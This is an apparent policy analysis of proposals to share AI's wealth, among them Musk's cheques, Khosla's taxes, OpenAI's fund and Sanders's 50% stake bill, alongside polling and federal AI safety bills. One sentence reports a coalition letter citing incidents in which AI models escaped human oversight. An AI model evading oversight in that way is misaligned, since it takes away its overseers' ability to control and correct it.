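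In 2016, 77% of Swiss voters rejected an unconditional basic income, and in October 2025 more than 60% of voters in Hamburg turned down a trial of one for about 2,000 residents. Most people in both places had jobs, so for them a basic income mainly meant higher taxes. They might vote differently after losing their wages, but Khosla wants a system in place before most people lose theirs.

### Why people want to slow AI down

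In his essay, Khosla blames resistance on established interests, opportunistic politicians and modern-day Luddites. Fear for jobs is certainly one reason for it, but many people who want slower progress worry about safety, and robots that made everything cheap wouldn't reassure them.

In September, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might one day threaten human survival, and 86% wanted independent safety standards for AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reports another poll, in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all. Musk's age of abundance depends on that kind of AI. However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it.

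The organised campaign for limits has a similar aim. On 16 September a coalition wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for binding safety standards, independent audits and freedom for states to go further than Congress. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the groups cited whistleblowers' accounts and incidents that summer in which AI models escaped human oversight, and argued that voluntary promises limit companies only as much as the companies allow. Nothing in the letter is about jobs or income, even though one of the signatories, Economic Security Project Action, belongs to a network that campaigns for cash payments.

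Some leaders of AI companies have also called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, as Ortutay and Sanders note. President Trump has resisted, saying that China would gain an advantage. Their support makes it hard to dismiss the whole movement as Luddites. A slowdown would make Musk miss his 2036 date, as he has missed others, but people who believe in abundance would lose little by waiting two years for goods they expect to have for centuries.

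Campaigns to protect jobs are different, because they would hold back AI that works well. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a human on board self-driving heavy trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts have a contract that keeps fully automated equipment out of their ports until 2030. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, mainly because of worries about what chatbots might tell vulnerable patients, though the ban also protects therapists' jobs.

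None of these measures alone could stop abundance, since each covers one kind of work in one place. Khosla's remark that populists can slow AI but not stop it seems right so far. But the future Musk describes would require robots to take over the work in trucking, ports, construction and farming, and unions or voters will fight to keep many of those jobs.

A truck driver would have good reason to fight automation. The median American heavy-truck driver earns about $57,000 a year. If automation costs him that and he receives Khosla's $1,000 rebate, he is far worse off, even if freight gets much cheaper for everybody else. A promise to replace most of his income for ten years might change his mind, if he believed it. So the two dangers in Khosla's condition are connected, because people will try harder to block the machines if they don't expect a share of what the machines produce.

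### Who would pay, and who would own the companies

The main American plans differ most in whether they take anything from the current owners of AI.

| Plan | Who pays | Who receives | When it starts | Who controls the assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's Treasury cheques | Nobody directly, since the money is new | Everyone | No date | Current owners |
| Khosla's taxes and fund | People who sell assets, and users of AI computing and robots | 75 million people get a rebate | 2028 and 2030 | Current owners, plus a state fund |
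| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Undecided | Every citizen | No date | A public fund |
| Altman's 5% stake | Leading AI companies, in shares | The public, through a federal fund | No date | Mostly current owners |
| Sanders's wealth fund | AI companies with sales over $200 million, in shares | Everyone in America | Once the bill passes | A seven-member commission, with half the shares |
| Trump accounts | The Treasury, families and donors | Children | July 2026 | Private funds, on each child's behalf |

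Musk has consistently favoured cheques. In April he called them the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI, in a post that The Washington Times (2026) says had more than 32 million views within hours. In June, as politicians discussed public stakes in AI companies, he rejected government ownership. "Better just to send money directly to the people from the Treasury," he wrote, as The American Bazaar (2026) reported. Whether cheques would cause inflation depends on how much output grows. Even if Musk is right about that growth, recipients would have no claim on the companies and would depend on Congress to keep paying them, as Alaskans depend on their legislature.

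Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used to support basic income and helped pay for the largest American trial of it. In April he told The Atlantic that he now favoured "collective ownership", according to Fortune (2026). That month OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a 13-page paper it presented as a way to start a conversation about changes too large for ordinary policy updates. The paper proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including those who own no shares, a stake in the growth AI brings.

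OpenAI admitted in the paper that the gains might "concentrate within a small number of firms like OpenAI", as The Decoder noted. It also suggested shifting taxes from wages to capital and taxing companies that replace workers with machines. It left AI companies and policymakers to work out who would provide the fund's initial money. Some readers doubted the company's motives, according to Brave New Coin's *OpenAI Calls for New Deal-Scale Policy Overhaul to Prepare America for Superintelligence*. They have some reason to, since the plan doesn't say what OpenAI itself would pay. By June the company had received more than 400 responses and was choosing researchers to fund.

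Altman became more specific in July, when he floated the idea that leading AI companies should each give 5% of their equity to a US fund, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.

He has also suggested a "Universal Basic Compute", which would give people a share of what AI can do. In 2024 he said people could use their share, sell it or give it away. But computing keeps getting cheaper, so a share would lose resale value. At the late-2024 price of $0.07 per million tokens, an allowance worth $1,000 would have been about 14 billion tokens. If the price fell by another 99%, the same tokens would sell for $10. They could still do as much work, so they would be valuable to someone running a business but nearly useless for paying rent.

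Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, wants far more than 5%. The bill he introduced on 18 June would impose a one-time tax of 50% on the stock of the largest AI companies and put the shares in a fund. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* says the fund could begin by paying everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. Roll Call (2026) reported a threshold of $200 million in annual sales, which would include many companies much smaller than OpenAI.

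Trump was also interested in public stakes. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reports that early in June he planned to meet AI companies about giving Americans equity in them, although no legal mechanism for this existed. His government had already taken stakes in the chipmaker Intel and in IBM. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*, Vice President JD Vance said Trump supported the idea but preferred "pre-distribution" to cash. Pre-distribution means giving people assets before the gains arrive, so that the government has less to redistribute afterwards.

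Surprisingly, Trump, Sanders and Altman are on the same side, though one wants ten times as much as another. Musk is the exception, and he would lose a lot under Sanders's bill. He would have to separate SpaceX's AI business from its rockets and give half of the AI business to the public. If the new shares carried ordinary votes, his voting power in the AI business would fall from over 80% to a little over 40%, less than the government's.

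Semafor's *Progressives skeptical of tech billionaires’ UBI support* (2026) reported in April that progressives in the House doubted Musk and Altman were sincere about supporting a universal basic income. Their doubts matter because most of the votes for large payments would have to come from the left.

### What a public stake would pay

Sanders's figures imply that the companies are worth about $14 trillion. Paying out 5% a year of half that value, or $7 trillion, would give each American about $1,000 a year. A 5% stake in the same companies, as Altman suggests, would pay about $100. Labour income is now about $43,500 per American, so neither payment would come close to replacing wages at current share prices.

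But unlike fixed payments, public shares should rise in value if AI makes its owners rich, so they are a kind of insurance against a few companies keeping nearly everything. Suppose Khosla is right and most of the country's $15 trillion in labour income disappears. If all $15 trillion became profit for the companies in Sanders's fund, the public's half would be worth about $21,700 per person a year. If competition turned it into lower prices instead, profits would be much smaller, but people would need less money.

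A fund's holdings therefore matter. OpenAI's fund would invest in the broader economy as well as in AI companies, so it would lose less in a crash and gain less if a handful of AI companies came to dominate. Sanders's would hold only shares in AI companies. His office says the companies would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but the dividend would still fall.

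Paying that dividend could also be difficult at first. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have no profits to distribute, and the big technology companies that do pay dividends pay far less than 5% of their share price. The fund might have to sell shares to raise the cash. If it sold 5% of its holdings every year, the public's stake would shrink from 50% to about 30% in a decade.

Critics quoted by The Center Square say the bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and push them abroad, and one called it "nutty". A company can't escape a one-time tax on its existing shares by moving abroad after the tax takes effect. But founders of new companies could avoid a future tax by starting them abroad, and they would probably expect the government to impose another one. A 5% stake would deter far fewer of these founders.

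### When the owner is the government

Sanders is more interested in control than in the thousand dollars. The public, he said, "must have the ability to slow it down". The president would nominate the seven members of his commission from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would use the public's votes to block company decisions it thought would hurt Americans. The bill addresses both halves of Khosla's condition, though he would presumably strongly dislike its approach to one of them.

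Sanders's commission would be the largest shareholder in nearly every important American AI company. He cites Norway and Alaska as precedents, but neither has a fund that works this way. Norway's fund invests only abroad and can't hold more than 10% of a listed company's voting shares. It votes on matters such as executive pay but doesn't run companies.

The commission's two jobs would also conflict. If it delayed a dangerous model, the company's share price might fall, and a few months later everyone in America might get a smaller dividend. Politicians would hear about the smaller dividend, but not about any disaster the delay had prevented. States that depend on oil revenue have similar difficulty cutting production. A fund that held 5% and left safety to a regulator would face less of this pressure but have less power over the companies.

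Under Musk's plan, the owners of the machines keep every vote. Khosla's plan also leaves them most of their power, and even generous cheques wouldn't change that much under either plan. Until AI is in charge, somebody will be deciding how quickly to build it, though Musk might say this doesn't matter because AI will take over soon.

### What has become law

Of these plans, only Trump accounts have become law. Congress created them in a large tax bill in July 2025. The Treasury puts $1,000 into an account for each American child born between 2025 and 2028, and parents and others can add up to $5,000 a year. The money goes into funds that track American shares, so the children will own small pieces of the big AI companies.

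The programme would be a poor answer to a loss of wages by 2036. Only about 14 million children, or 4% of the population, qualify for the $1,000, and the oldest of them turn 18 in 2043. By then the $1,000 will be worth about $3,400 in today's money if shares return 7% a year after inflation, or about $27,000 if AI pushes returns to 20%. The accounts make everyone born in those four years an owner of shares, but they may widen the gap between rich and poor children, because families who can afford to add $5,000 a year will have far more.

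Congress has done very little about AI itself. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One draft, the Great American AI Act, would require companies to disclose mass layoffs related to AI (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). These disclosures would help economists measure the layoffs, but the requirement wouldn't provide money to anyone.

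The leading federal AI bills deal with safety, not income. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing advanced models, which is roughly how the Trump administration already operates without a law. Trahan wrote the first version of FRONTIER with a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and two more Republicans backed it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), but Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version.

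The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, limit how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think it could effectively ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban could matter a great deal for Musk's timeline, because the strongest argument for abundance by 2036 relies on AI taking over that research. But most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and by then AI may be doing much more of the research.

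California and New York acted sooner, passing laws in 2025 that require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but those laws don't distribute any money either.

Jason Stockwood, Britain's investment minister, told the Financial Times early in 2026 that the government was considering a basic income to support workers in areas highly exposed to AI, according to Fortune. This would cost less than paying everybody, but it would miss people elsewhere who lost their jobs, and discussing the idea doesn't commit the government to funding it. Ireland already pays about 2,000 artists €325 a week through a scheme designed to support the arts.

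### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. Any bill that hasn't passed by then expires, so Sanders, Schiff and Trahan will have to reintroduce theirs. Roll Call judged in June that Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats will be more receptive to it, but many will not want the government to own half of the AI industry.

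The election helped safety bills more than plans to share AI's wealth. Transformer, the newsletter Hashim and colleagues write for, judged in November that AI had decided few races apart from some local contests and ballot measures. But the AI industry's campaign groups did badly and groups campaigning for safety did well, so politicians who feared the industry's money now have less reason to.

Neither party has earned much trust on AI. Labow reports that in the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI. A party that found a popular position could gain a lot of support.

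Trump can veto any bill the new Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. He is likely to block higher taxes on capital until he leaves office in January 2029. A public stake in AI companies has a better chance because he has said he wants one, but it would probably be closer to Altman's 5% than to Sanders's 50%.

Khosla may be right that AI will be the biggest issue of the 2028 presidential election. But Hashim and colleagues report that voters in a poll Transformer published in December wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. If a new president adopted Khosla's plan and Congress passed it during 2029, its 2030 taxes could start on time. The government would then have about six years to build up the payments before 2036. If the slowdown came first, the government might have longer.
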